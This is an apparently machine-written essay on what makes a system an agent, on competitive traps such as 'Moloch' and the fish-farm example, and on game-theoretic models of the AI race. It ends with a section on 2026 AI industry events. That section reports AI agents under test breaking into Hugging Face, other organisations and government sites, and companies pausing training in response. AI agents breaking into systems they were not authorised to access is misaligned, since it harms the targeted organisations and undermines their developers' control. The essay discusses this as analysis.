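# Can a Human-Made System Pursue Goals It Does Not Understand? Competition, Technology, Institutions and AI as Agents

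## What counts as an agent, a goal and understanding a goal

People attribute goals to many things that are not people. Economists model firms as maximisers of profit, biologists write about selfish genes, and critics of technology describe it as if it had a will of its own. Software companies now sell AI "agents", programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Some of this talk is literally true, some is useful shorthand, and some leads people to look for an intention that doesn't exist. The difference matters most when a human-made system brings about something that none of its makers wanted, because how people can correct it depends on what kind of thing it is. For example, an argument may persuade a person to give up a bad goal, but a thermostat's target can only be changed by adjusting its setting.

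Philosophers have usually started from the case of an adult human who does something on purpose. Pacherie (2026) points out in *Agency* that this makes it difficult to say anything positive about simpler forms of agency. Comparing the person with a thermostat and a chess program makes it easier to see what is in dispute.

### Goals, and how designers hand them over

An agent is a system that has some picture of its surroundings, has goals, and acts to make its surroundings match those goals. A person is an agent, and a chess program plausibly is too, since it stores the position on the board and searches for moves that lead to a win. "Optimising process" is a much broader term for anything that reliably pushes the world towards one kind of outcome, whether or not it represents that outcome. The standard example is natural selection, which fills the world with animals that are good at leaving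 descendants, although no part of the process represents such an animal. Unlike natural selection, the chess program has a represented goal, meaning a goal that a system encodes internally and uses to choose its actions.

A thermostat's dial setting represents a target temperature, its sensor tracks the room's temperature, and the two together determine whether the heating comes on. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether this amounts to having a goal and a representation of the surroundings.

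An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve something else. For the chess program, checkmate is a final goal and capturing the queen is an instrumental one. The distinction is less clear in people, since someone may start saving money to buy a house and end up caring mainly about the money. Some instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources, help with almost any final goal, so they figure heavily in arguments about advanced AI.

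A specification is the instruction, reward or rule by which designers tell a system what to pursue. A householder wants to be comfortable, but a thermostat can only be set to a temperature, so the specification becomes 20°C. The temperature at one spot on the wall is then a proxy, a measurable stand-in for comfort. Similarly, a programmer might make a chess program judge positions by counting pieces, a reasonable proxy for winning because the side with more pieces usually wins. But a program that simply maximises the count will take a rook offered as bait and lose to checkmate two moves later. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: a measure that tracks what people want tends to stop tracking it once it becomes the target.

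For systems that learn, the specification is often a reward, a score that training uses to strengthen some behaviours over others. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) quotes the standard textbook by Sutton and Barto, which describes rewards as numbers that the agent "seeks to maximize". But training strengthens whatever behaviour happened to score well, so the trained system may pursue something other than the score, or nothing at all. A child praised for neat handwriting may come to care about neatness or about praise, or may just write neatly out of habit. Alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend, can therefore fail because the reward is a poor proxy for what they intend, or because the system learns to pursue something else even when the reward is a good proxy.

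### Three accounts of agency

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the most permissive account. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) imagined an opponent trying to predict a chess computer's next move. The opponent could take the physical stance and trace the machine's physical state through the laws of nature, which Dennett thought possible in principle but hopeless in practice. The opponent could also take the design stance and follow the program's instructions, assuming that nothing breaks, but Dennett thought the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex even for their own designers to predict this way. The remaining option is the intentional stance, which is to suppose that the machine has certain goals (checkmate, winning pieces, defence) and certain information about the board, and to work out the most rational move. Anything whose behaviour people can explain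 and predict this way is an intentional system.

Dennett thought it was misplaced to doubt whether the computer really has beliefs and desires, because the predictions are the same whatever we call the things we ascribe to it. The choice of stance is practical, so an opponent takes the intentional stance and a repairman takes the physical one. None of this depends on what the machine is made of, where it came from or whether it is conscious. The intentional stance does assume that the machine is well designed, which Dennett conceded is a weakness, because it wrongly predicts that a badly designed program will make the rational move.

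An obvious objection is that these terms count too many things as agents. We could say that a thermostat perceived a temperature below 65 degrees, wanted 65, and thought that closing the switch would achieve it. Bennett's *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* discusses this description and sets a "unity condition" on such talk. An animal seeks food in many different ways, in response to different sensory inputs. Saying that the animal wants food shows what all those episodes have in common, which a purely physiological description is unlikely to do. A thermostat does one thing by one mechanism, so by that standard, saying that it wants something adds nothing to a description of the mechanism.

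*Intentional Systems* has long influenced people who work on AI safety. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an essay written for them, recommends that they stop talking about whether future systems will or won't "be agents". This advice is sensible for predicting what a system will do, but it is less helpful to an engineer who wants to change what the system pursues and so needs to know whether there is anything inside it to change.

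The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit define agency by what happens inside a system. *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) summarises their 2011 book as setting three conditions that are necessary for agency and together sufficient. The system must have representational states, which work as beliefs, and motivational states, which work as desires, and it must be able to process both to act on them. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), List gives the example of someone who believes that there is tea in the kitchen, wants tea, and goes to the kitchen. The account does not mention neurons. List and Pettit meant it to cover organisations as well as individuals, and List also applies it to robots.

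List calls Dennett an interpretivist, someone who thinks that being an agent just means being successfully interpretable as one. List himself is a realist, so he treats successful interpretation as good but fallible evidence that the three conditions hold. If a table listed a strong reply to every possible chess position, for example, an opponent would do well to treat it as if it wanted to win. But the table encodes no goal and weighs no options, so on the realist view it is not an agent.

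The three conditions are weak enough that, read loosely, a thermostat meets them again. They may also be incomplete. Shea argues in *Representation and Agency* that a system with complicated machinery for choosing what to do is more likely to undermine in one action what it was aiming at in another, so it also needs mechanisms that keep its behaviour coherent. Shea notes that human beings manage this imperfectly.

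A group mostly at the AI company DeepMind took a different route and looked for an experiment. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, define an agent, roughly, as a system that would switch to another policy if its actions had different effects. (A policy is a rule for choosing actions given what one observes.) Their smallest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and slips to the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse heads right, its chance of reaching the cheese is

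0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

against 0.30 if it heads left. Now put the cheese on the right only one time in ten, and let the mouse find this out over repeated trials. The two figures swap, and a mouse that is after the cheese starts going left. It would also start going left if the cheese stayed where it was and the ice became so slippery that three steps in four went the wrong way.

Kenton and colleagues turn this into a general test by separating what happens on a given occasion (the choice, the position, the cheese) from the rules behind it (how slippery the ice is, where the cheese tends to be, how the mouse decides). The experimenter changes one of the rules, gives the system a chance to learn of the change, and checks whether its way of deciding changes. An algorithm then uses the responses to identify which variables are decisions and which outcomes those decisions serve. A mouse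 that walks the wrong way on the first day after someone moves the cheese has not failed the test, because it has not yet had a chance to learn of the change.

A rock that happens to fit a pipe can block it as well as a plug, but it fails the test because it would not be bigger if the pipe were wider. The thermostat also fails, because if an engineer swapped the heater for a cooler, it would still switch the cooler on in a cold room. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the swap, so the thermostat together with the process that created it passes. Kenton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about most systems trained by reinforcement learning. The training process is an agent, but the finished policy, once frozen, generally is not. This is, as they say, an insight into where simple agents get their goal-directedness, but it also means that whether something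 counts as an agent depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. The conclusion about frozen policies should be applied carefully to newer machines. People pass the test easily partly because an experimenter can simply tell them that the consequences of their actions have changed. A language model with frozen weights that changes its plan when told the same thing would seem to pass for the same reason.

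The three accounts differ, then, on what makes something an agent. For Dennett it is the success of somebody's predictions, for List and Pettit it is how the system works inside, and for Kenton's group it is what the system would do if the world worked differently. But adaptation and inner representation are connected. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) describes a simulated doctor whose treatments change as the diseases in a population change. From those changes alone, the researchers could reconstruct which variables caused which, with high accuracy even when they allowed the doctor fairly serious mistakes. A system that adapts well enough thus carries a good deal of information about how its world works. However, the doctor in these tests was a calculation of good decisions for each environment, so the experiment does not show what any trained network contains. It also concerns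 the system's picture of the world more than its goal.

Some researchers treat agency as a matter of degree. Chan and colleagues consider an algorithmic system more agentic the more it can reach a goal without being told how, the more directly it affects the world without a human in between, the more it acts as if designed for a quantifiable objective, and the further ahead it plans. A search engine, which leaves the user to choose, read and summarise the papers for a literature review, is therefore less agentic than a system that takes only the topic and returns the review. Chai and Railton (2026) likewise speak of AI systems exercising "some degree of agency", which they take to be a capacity to act upon the world and upon, or with, other agents. Definitions of this kind suit people who regulate or buy such systems, but they are less useful for deciding whether a goal exists inside one.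 For that, List and Pettit's functional conditions seem the better definition, and the causal test seems the best available evidence short of examining the system's internal workings.

### Searle's objection to machine purposes

All of these accounts allow a machine to have goals. The American philosopher John Searle held that it can have them only in a borrowed sense. Philosophers use "intentionality" for the property of being about something, as a belief can be about the rain. As Nanay (2006) states Searle's argument, human intentionality is intrinsic, while a computer's is derived from that of the person who programmed it. An encyclopedia contains information about thousands of things only because people wrote it for people to read. It is still a tool when loaded onto a computer that answers questions, and on this view so is the chess program with its "goal" of winning.

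Dennett accepted the point about artefacts but took it further. His example was a vending machine built to accept American quarters, which its owners ship to Panama, where for some years the quarter-balboa was a coin of the same weight, size and metal. The machine itself is unchanged, but the internal state that used to register a quarter now registers a quarter-balboa, and a real American quarter counts as a fake. What the machine's states are about depends on what people use it for, and Searle would agree up to this point.

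Next Dennett asked his readers to imagine someone who wants to hibernate until the year 2401 and builds a robot to carry and protect the capsule. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger and perhaps bargain with other robots without guidance, so it must form its own plans and secondary goals. Some of those plans may take centuries, and some may be bad for the sleeper. Another robot might even persuade the sleeper's robot to serve a different cause. If the robot's purposes are still only derived from its owner's, Dennett argued, then human purposes are derived too, because natural selection built human bodies as what Richard Dawkins called survival machines for genes. Searle's contrast between people and artefacts then disappears.

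Many philosophers were not persuaded. *Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006) argues that Dennett establishes none of the conclusions he seems to want, at least about the contents of thoughts, and that street signs and sentences get their meaning from thoughts, which do not get theirs from anything else. Nanay argues that Dennett misunderstands how natural selection works. Fred Dretske took a middle position, that an artefact could not have original intentionality when it was made but might acquire some by learning from its surroundings. Jerry Fodor objected that this requires a sharp line between the period in which a state is acquiring its meaning and the period in which it has one, and that nothing marks the change. If Dretske was right despite this objection, a trained network has a better claim to purposes of its own than the hand-written chess programs of 1971 had.

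We can study systems that escape their makers' intentions without settling this. Searle could describe the robot heading away from the sleeper as a tool that has gone badly wrong, and Dennett could describe it as an agent with plans, but both would be describing the same behavior. A borrowed purpose can still diverge from the purpose it came from. On Dennett's view, this happens whenever people use contraception.

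### Pursuing a goal without understanding it

Dennett's reply relies on the odd fact that natural selection produces designs for good reasons, although nothing in the process represents a reason. Hearts exist because they pump blood, but no one had that thought while hearts were evolving. Dennett called such a reason a free-floating rationale. For example, a newly hatched cuckoo rolls the other eggs out of the nest. The behavior is explained by the fact that it removes competitors for the foster parents' attention, though the chick surely knows nothing about this.

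The best-known example in this literature is a digger wasp of the genus *Sphex*. The wasp paralyses a cricket as food for her young, drags it to the entrance of her burrow, goes inside to check, then comes out and pulls it in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and checks the burrow again. In the popular version, which Dennett helped to spread over about thirty years, she will do this forty times without ever dragging the cricket straight in. Philosophers have concluded that she has no conception of what the routine is for.

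The evidence does not support the picture of the wasp as a purely mechanical insect. Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the anecdote to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who reported it in 1879 and added a few lines later that wasps in another colony saw through the trick after two or three attempts. In the most careful later study that Keijzer found, Jane Brockmann (1985) moved the prey to fifteen different positions for each of 31 wasps. Twelve repeated the visit all fifteen times, ten broke out of the loop, five gave up looking for the prey, and four did not finish for other reasons. Brockmann also suggested that wasps go back in every time because prey can easily get stuck when they drag it in backwards.

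The wasp is still a fair example of the simplest way a system can pursue a goal it does not understand. A wasp that drags the cricket straight in after four failures has changed her method, which shows flexibility about means, but not that she has any idea the cricket will feed a larva she will never meet. Her behaviour has a reason, though nobody has that reason in mind. It helps her offspring survive, and as far as anyone can tell, that goal is not represented in her at all.

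A chess program falls short of understanding in another way. It represents checkmate and chooses moves because they lead there, but it doesn't grasp why anyone would want to play, so it will easily beat a six-year-old who needed an encouraging game. The thermostat, so far as it represents a goal, doesn't grasp the point of its goal either, and will heat an empty house all winter. This failure shows when pursuing the goal doesn't serve its purpose. Failing to grasp the point is different from grasping it and not caring. A student who knows what an exam is for may still cram for it and forget everything by June, and explaining the purpose further would not help.

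A system can also know that its statement of the goal is incomplete. Someone might ask a colleague to book "the cheapest flight" without mentioning that a departure at four in the morning is unacceptable. A sensible colleague treats the instruction as a clue to what the traveller wants and checks before paying. The colleague's incomplete understanding does much less harm because the colleague allows for it. Some AI researchers have proposed building machines that do the same.

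"Understanding" here is a functional notion. It concerns what a system represents and how it behaves when the literal wording of its goal diverges from the goal's purpose. It leaves open whether the system is conscious, so a machine might understand a goal very well in this sense and feel nothing. Dennett deliberately kept consciousness out of his definition, and Chan and colleagues do the same in theirs.

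### Four questions

Given all this, asking whether a market or an AI system "really wants" something is a poor way to begin, since the question runs together several matters on which the answers can differ. It is better to ask:

1. Does the system adapt its means to reach the outcome?
2. Does it represent that outcome?
3. Does any person want the outcome?
4. Can people correct the system?

For the thermostat, the outcome is a room at 20°C. It adapts only in a limited way. It runs the heater for longer on a cold night, but it has no other way to reach the target and would keep running the heater even if that began to cool the room. The position of the dial represents the target in a limited sense, but nothing in the thermostat represents comfort. The householder wants the outcome, or something close to it, and can quickly correct the thermostat by turning the dial.

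The wasp is almost the opposite case. The outcome is surviving offspring, and she adapts her means to it within limits, as Brockmann's experiment showed. She keeps track of her burrow and her prey, but there is no sign that she represents the outcome those efforts serve. No person wants that outcome, and natural selection cannot want anything. An experimenter can stop the behaviour by confusing her or taking the cricket away for good, but this does not change what the behaviour is for. The wasp has no setting that corresponds to the goal, and there is nobody to complain to about it.

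## Competition that no participant wants: Moloch and the race to build AI

The digger wasp's routine helps her offspring, though she does not represent that end. Competition between people, by contrast, can produce results that help none of them, even when they all see what is coming. Two fishing companies may both know that a stock is close to collapse and still keep fishing, because each expects the other to catch whatever it leaves. This is a multipolar trap, a competition in which each participant gains by giving up something valued, so that all end up worse off. People who write about AI often call it Moloch.

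### From a poem to a theory of incentives

Moloch is a god in the Hebrew Bible to whom worshippers sacrificed children. In the second part of "Howl" (1956), a long chant against a civilisation of banks, armies, smokestacks and bombs, the American poet Allen Ginsberg calls all of these Moloch. Kingsnorth quotes the chant in *What Progress Wants* and thinks Ginsberg sensed that the spirit of his age was outside human control.

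The blogger Scott Alexander gave Moloch its current meaning in "Meditations on Moloch" (2014). He asks why so many arrangements survive although everyone hates them, and uses "Moloch" as the name for whatever keeps them going. In a joke scripture that he quotes, a man complains to a goddess about war and robbery, and she asks what is wrong with that if it is what people want. He says that nobody wants it, so she tells him to stop. The joke works because no single person can stop first without losing out to the people who carry on.

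The word has since become common in arguments about technology. Many writers connect it with AI, including Mogi in *AI, Moloch, and the race to the bottom*. The introduction to that essay also attributes addictive social media and the world's stock of nuclear weapons to Molochian dynamics. The variant "Techno-Moloch" has no settled definition. Here it means technology driven by competition, pictured as a single being with its own appetite.

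The image is false if taken literally, and Alexander never meant it that way. He says that thinking of the system as an agent is useful because it shows how unlike an agent the system is. If one person ran the world and ordered every country to buy missiles that sit unused in silos, we would ask what that person was thinking. Nobody gave that order, so the explanation has to lie in each country's situation, since none dares disarm while its neighbours stay armed.

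### Rats and fish farms

Alexander's purest example is an island of rats. The first arrivals have more food than they need and spend their free time making art. They breed until there are ten thousand, the most the island can feed, and from then on some of each generation starve. One sect gives up art to spend longer looking for food, and slightly fewer of its young die. If its members leave five per cent more surviving offspring than the artists, a sect that begins as one rat in a hundred makes up more than half of the population after a hundred generations and over 99 per cent after two hundred. The island still has ten thousand rats, no better fed than before, and almost none of them make art.

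No rat needs to want this or even notice it. A rat that foresaw it and kept painting in protest would only leave fewer descendants. The island changes because some rats replace others, much as natural selection changes a species.

The fish farm example differs in that the participants stay the same and change their behaviour. It comes from *The Non-Libertarian FAQ* (2017), a repost of an essay Alexander wrote about five years earlier, which he warns no longer completely reflects his views. A thousand farms share a lake. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each farm's waste lowers every farm's earnings by $1 a month, so none of them earns anything. A filter that removes a farm's waste costs $300 a month. If all the farms install one, each earns $700 a month.

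Then a farmer called Steve switches his filter off. He earns $999 and everyone else earns $699. The others see this and start to follow him. When *k* farms are running without a filter,

a farm without a filter earns 1,000 − *k*, and a farm with one earns 700 − *k*.

Once 400 farms have switched off their filters, Steve earns $600 and the farms still filtering earn $300. Alexander points out that Steve now earns less than when everybody filtered, though this has been true since the 301st farm switched off. Steve persuades everyone except Mike to sign a pact to use filters. Mike then earns $999 while the signatories earn $699, and farms start switching off their filters again.

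Steve cannot escape by being cleverer. Suppose *m* of the other farms have no filter. Steve earns 700 − *m* with his filter on and 1,000 − (*m* + 1) with it off, so switching it off gains him $299 whatever the others do. More generally, let a filter cost *c*, let a farm's waste cost each farm *d*, and let there be *n* farms. A farm that cares only about its own profit skips the filter when *c* is greater than *d*. All of them are better off with filters than without when *c* is less than *nd*. The trap exists when both hold:

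*d* < *c* < *nd*, which on the lake is 1 < 300 < 1,000.

Three changes would therefore make it profitable to run a filter. The first is a fine of more than $299 a month for running without one. Steve does roughly this in Alexander's story when he declares himself King of the Lake and threatens anyone who won't comply. The second is a filter that costs less than a dollar a month. The third, which Alexander doesn't discuss, is fewer owners. A company with 400 farms loses $400 a month for every filter it leaves off, so it would pay the $300 out of self-interest. Alexander notes that dividing the lake into private plots does not help, because the waste drifts across the boundaries.

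The sums also show why the lake is not an agent that wants to be dirty. If somebody handed out free filters that cost nothing to run, the pollution would end that day. An agent that wanted dirty water would look for another way to foul it, but the farmers would be glad to have the lake clean. The competition does adapt, but towards each owner's profit, and it produces pollution only while polluting is profitable. The thousand farmers can all predict that the lake will be ruined, but none of them has that as a goal. They can correct the outcome by changing which choices are profitable. The only people to persuade are the farmers themselves, who would have to agree to the new rules, and a farmer in Mike's position has a reason to hold out.

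### Four restraints, and a remedy

Alexander gives four reasons why life isn't much worse, given how easy these traps are to fall into. The first is spare resources. When a dead whale sinks to the sea floor, the animals that reach it first have more food than they can eat, so for a while they needn't compete. He thinks that people today are living through such a period, and that this is why they can spend resources on art and philosophy. The second reason is physical limits. A plantation owner who stopped his slaves from eating or sleeping would get less work out of them, so cruelty stops being profitable before it reaches the worst he could do.

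Competition also often gives people what they want. An Ethiopian coffee plantation struggling to survive still has to grow coffee that Americans will buy and offer jobs that Ethiopians will take. The last restraint is coordination, which for Alexander means agreements and a way to enforce them. Governments provide this, as do schools that punish cheating and friends who shun a cheat.

The third restraint is weaker than it looks, because customers are in a trap of their own. *The Non-Libertarian FAQ* gives the example of a company with a million customers who each pay it $100 a year. The company does something that disgusts all of them but earns it $10 million. A customer who leaves costs the company $100 but must pay a competitor $50 more. The company loses money by its conduct only if more than 100,000 customers leave, and each of them would do better to stay and let the others boycott it.

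Alexander expects technology to weaken all four. He defines a trap as an opportunity to give up something valued in return for a competitive advantage, and new technology creates such opportunities. Drugs that replaced sleep would move the physical limit on overwork. Digital minds that could copy themselves would use up spare resources as fast as anyone produced them. A plantation with coffee-picking robots doesn't have to attract workers, and if machines did everything more cheaply, most people would have no useful work to offer and little money to spend. All this can happen if someone takes each opportunity as it comes up, even if technology has no direction of its own. Alexander is less sure about coordination, because the internet helps people to organise but also helps them to trade in ways that no government can trace or stop.

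He hopes a superintelligence will end the competition. This would be an AI far more capable than people in nearly everything, which shares human values and gets far enough ahead of its rivals to prevent any further contest. He calls it a gardener for the universe. His remedy requires one system to pull far ahead of the rest, which may not happen. It also requires the builders to specify human values well enough for the system to serve them, because no competitors would remain to limit the damage from even a slight error.

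### How selfish, and how trapped?

Alexander's critics mostly reply that people do not behave like the participants in his examples. He imagines a country with two rules: everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must help kill anyone who breaks a rule or speaks against one. Every citizen hates this system, but it lasts because each expects the others to enforce it. However, if someone says over dinner that the system is absurd, the rest of the family will not kill them as the rules require, and they all learn that they agree. The same conversation can spread to friends and then to their friends, so the example works only if citizens have no one they trust.

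People also cooperate more in the prisoner's dilemma than theory predicts. In this game, each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. When Khadjavi and Lange had prisoners play it for *Prisoners and their dilemma* (2013), many cooperated. Outside the laboratory, people usually meet again, so someone who cheats can expect to be cheated in return. Some races to the bottom that theory predicts are also hard to find. Wheeler (2001), in *Racing to the bottom?*, found no race in developing countries to attract foreign investment by cutting air pollution standards.

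On this view, the farmers should sign a contract that binds them only once everyone has signed, and that lets a court fine anyone who then switches off a filter. Nobody risks being the only one to comply, and Mike's trick stops working. This is a good solution, but it relies on enforcement by a court, which Alexander already counts as his fourth restraint. The critics and Alexander therefore agree about how people get out of traps. They disagree about how often the means are available, and Alexander's example of the northern cod fishery, which collapsed although the fishermen had plenty of warning, shows that sometimes they aren't.

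Goodwill also makes more difference among fish farmers than among rats. A farmer who cares a little about the neighbours may keep the filter running and merely earn less. But when competition is so fierce that the less ruthless go out of business, their goodwill is lost too. The effect of goodwill therefore depends largely on how close real competitors are to going out of business. Most companies can give up some profit without failing, because they keep some customers out of habit or have a product that others can't quite match.

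Putting one power in charge has its own difficulty. Alexander describes a monarch as standing outside every competition and so free of its incentives, though he grants that this leaves everyone subject to one person's whims. Several readers objected that no monarch has ever been in this position. Rulers need generals and officials to carry out their orders, and must keep them loyal, often at everyone else's expense, or be replaced. They also compete with other rulers. The hope that one well-meaning country might win the race to superintelligence meets a similar objection. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wants America to win partly to prevent lasting totalitarian rule, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an American monopoly could empower dictators at home.

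A superintelligence might not need generals. The objection about incentives would then lose its force, but so would the main check on rulers so far, other people's ability to refuse to obey. Carlsmith, who shares much of Alexander's concern about AI, is uneasy about the wish itself. In his reading, Alexander admits that perfect coordination risks a Stalin and then, by the end of the essay, accepts much of that risk. People who fear an AI that wants to control everything may propose to control everything themselves, and think this acceptable because their own values are good. Carlsmith points out that societies have learnt from experience to distrust people who want total control for good ends, and have built up individual rights and checks and balances as a result, though he does not conclude that nobody should seek power. He also thinks that Alexander's premise needs evidence, since it isn't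 obvious how much of a disadvantage goodness is in competition, or how much coordination to expect from minds cleverer than ours.

### Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

People who think the AI race cannot be stopped usually describe it as a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Each would prefer that both pause, but each does better by building AI whether or not the other pauses. This is the fish-farm argument with two farms, and it leaves out the chance that the winner loses control of what it has built. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay by the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, stresses that this risk makes AI different from ordinary weapons. A nuclear bomb mainly harms the enemy, and its builder has only retaliation to fear, whereas an uncontrolled superintelligence endangers everyone, including its builder.

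*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* works out the difference this makes. Let winning with a controlled AI be worth *W*, and losing to a rival's controlled AI cost the same amount. Let *q* be the chance that the winner loses control, and *D* the size of that loss to each side. If both sides pause, nothing changes and each gets 0. If both build, each is equally likely to win, so the gains and losses from winning cancel out and each side expects −*qD*. A side that builds alone expects (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*, and the side that let it do so expects −(1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*. Building while the rival pauses is therefore worth it only if

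*q* < *W* / (*W* + *D*).

If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is one in ten. With *W* = 1 and *D* = 9, the payoffs on either side of it are:

| | 5% chance of losing control | 20% chance of losing control |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0 | 0 |
| Build while the rival pauses | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| Both build | −0.45 | −1.80 |
| Pause while the rival builds | −1.40 | −2.60 |

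In the first column, building is always better, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. In the second, each side does best to do what it expects its rival to do, whether that is pausing or building. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together and who will each settle for a rabbit if they doubt the other. A pause can then last without punishment, provided each side can verify what the other is doing. How much a country would suffer by losing the race does not affect the threshold, although people usually cite that fear as the reason for racing.

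The result depends on how leaders value winning. One reader of the essay pointed out that a politician or executive who expects superintelligence to cure ageing may see it as the difference between dying and living almost indefinitely. For them *W* is very large, so even a very large risk is worth running. But the essay notes that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have both put the chance of disaster at ten per cent or more. At those odds, the race is no longer a prisoner's dilemma for them if they think disaster is at least nine times as bad as winning is good.

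*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that the two sides are equally strong and models a race in which one state is ahead of the other. The paper is a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Each state chooses between a complete pause and a race that carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, and caution slows a state down. Their choices depend on how large the gap is, how much the winner gains over the loser, how uncertain both are about whether superintelligence is feasible, and how bad they think losing control would be compared with the value of a safe victory. For each state, the paper calculates how bad disaster would have to be for pausing to be the better choice, first if the rival pauses and then if the rival races. These calculations lead to four possible outcomes.

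In "Safe Harmony" both states fear disaster so much that both pause. In "Preemption" both race, even if they recognise that this will probably end in ruin, because each fears the other's victory more. This is most likely when they are nearly level. "Trust" is the stag hunt again, where both would rather pause together but neither wants to pause alone. In "Subversion" the leader pauses because it fears disaster and will probably win even at a slower pace, while the state behind races because it sees a small chance of overtaking. A leader's restraint can therefore give its rival a reason to hurry. This can't happen in the fish farm example, where Steve gains the same $299 whatever the others do.

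In this model, a smaller prize for winning makes a pause easier to sustain. Moderate uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible also helps, because neither state can then be confident that a sprint would succeed. Roussel and colleagues think that the room for a pause is limited at present but growing, and cite polls and open letters as evidence that people increasingly fear losing control. This is the weakest step, because the model depends on the fears of decision-makers, which may be quite different from those of people who answer polls. The 15 per cent figure is also rough and comes from surveys of researchers who disagree widely. The model also assumes that two states are racing, which may be wrong. A reader of *The Selfish Moratorium* objected that China mostly wants cheap AI in wide use across its industry, and that the race to superintelligence is largely an American idea.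 If so, the rival that American developers are racing against is partly imaginary.

### What the companies did in 2026

Companies rather than states build the leading systems, and there are more than two such companies. A model described by UChicago Harris, the University of Chicago's school of public policy, covers competition among several firms. The firms in the model place enormous value on being first and accept that unsafe systems might end in catastrophe. As more of them enter the market, each devotes a larger share of its resources to speed. The fish farm owners act similarly, since an owner with a small share of the lake suffers little of the harm they cause.

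Anthropic changed its safety policy in February 2026 in the way these models would predict. It had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company dropped the pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In the KU Leuven model, too, a developer can stop without being overtaken only if it has a large lead.

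Anthropic and its main rival, OpenAI, then both paused anyway. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI says it suspended part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August (OpenAI, 2026, *Path to Astra*). Anthropic, whose own models had broken into three organisations during tests, announced that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some riskier training for several weeks (Anthropic, 2026, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*). In September, after further incidents, OpenAI stopped training its latest models and said it would resume only when it was confident of additional safeguards (Associated Press, 2026, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...*). It also reportedly shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model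 it had planned to release in October (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

This suggests that competition left the companies some choice, but it doesn't show that they were willing to sacrifice themselves for everyone else. In the lake example, a farm runs its filter voluntarily when its own waste costs it more than the filter does. Similarly, a company whose agents break into other people's computers faces angry customers, investigators and possibly lawsuits, so pausing for a few weeks may be cheaper even for a purely selfish firm. The trap arises when the harm falls on others, above all in a catastrophe that everyone would share and that no company could be made to pay for afterwards.

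For that, the companies would need to slow down together, and several of their leaders have now said so. Amodei's "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September, proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. As ANI (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...*, Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it, and Musk posted that Amodei was right. A letter from employees has almost the same title, "Pacing the Frontier". Of the three steps, the one Anthropic took would put it at the least disadvantage if rivals did not follow. Ten days after the essay, Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 5.5.

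Not everyone in the industry wants to slow down. ETV Bharat (2026) reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* that Mark Zuckerberg implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and mentioned that Meta had delayed a model over safety concerns. In a pure multipolar trap, all the participants would prefer a joint pause but have no way to bring it about. An executive who thinks the pause is unnecessary is pursuing a policy he believes in, and other people can argue with him about it.

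On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed a White House accord. The accord, which the Associated Press describes as voluntary in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Auditors could help the companies trust each other, since a company is more likely to hold back if it can check that its rivals are doing the same. But the accord has no equivalent of the court that fines farmers for switching off their filters, and controls inside each company do not set a common pace.

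The evidence best fits a partial trap. Competitive pressure is real and is the simplest explanation for Anthropic's decision in February to make any pause depend on its lead. But a company can stop for two weeks and survive, as OpenAI showed when it began releasing its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, within days of restarting its largest training run. Alexander writes that in a sufficiently intense competition nobody but Moloch has any choice about how business is done. That is true of his rats, but the AI companies have spare resources and a handful of decision-makers who know who the others are. It is fair to ask those people why they dropped a pledge or released a model, and "our rivals would have done it" is a good answer only if they have also tried to get their rivals to agree to stop.

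## Technology as a whole: does it have a direction of its own?

An executive who releases a risky AI system can blame the company's rivals, or make the more sweeping excuse that the technology was coming no matter who built it. People have talked about machines this way since the mid-nineteenth century, and some have concluded that technology as a whole has a direction of its own. But they disagree about what drives it, and the claim is much easier to defend on some accounts than on others.

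### From Butler's machines to Kelly's technium

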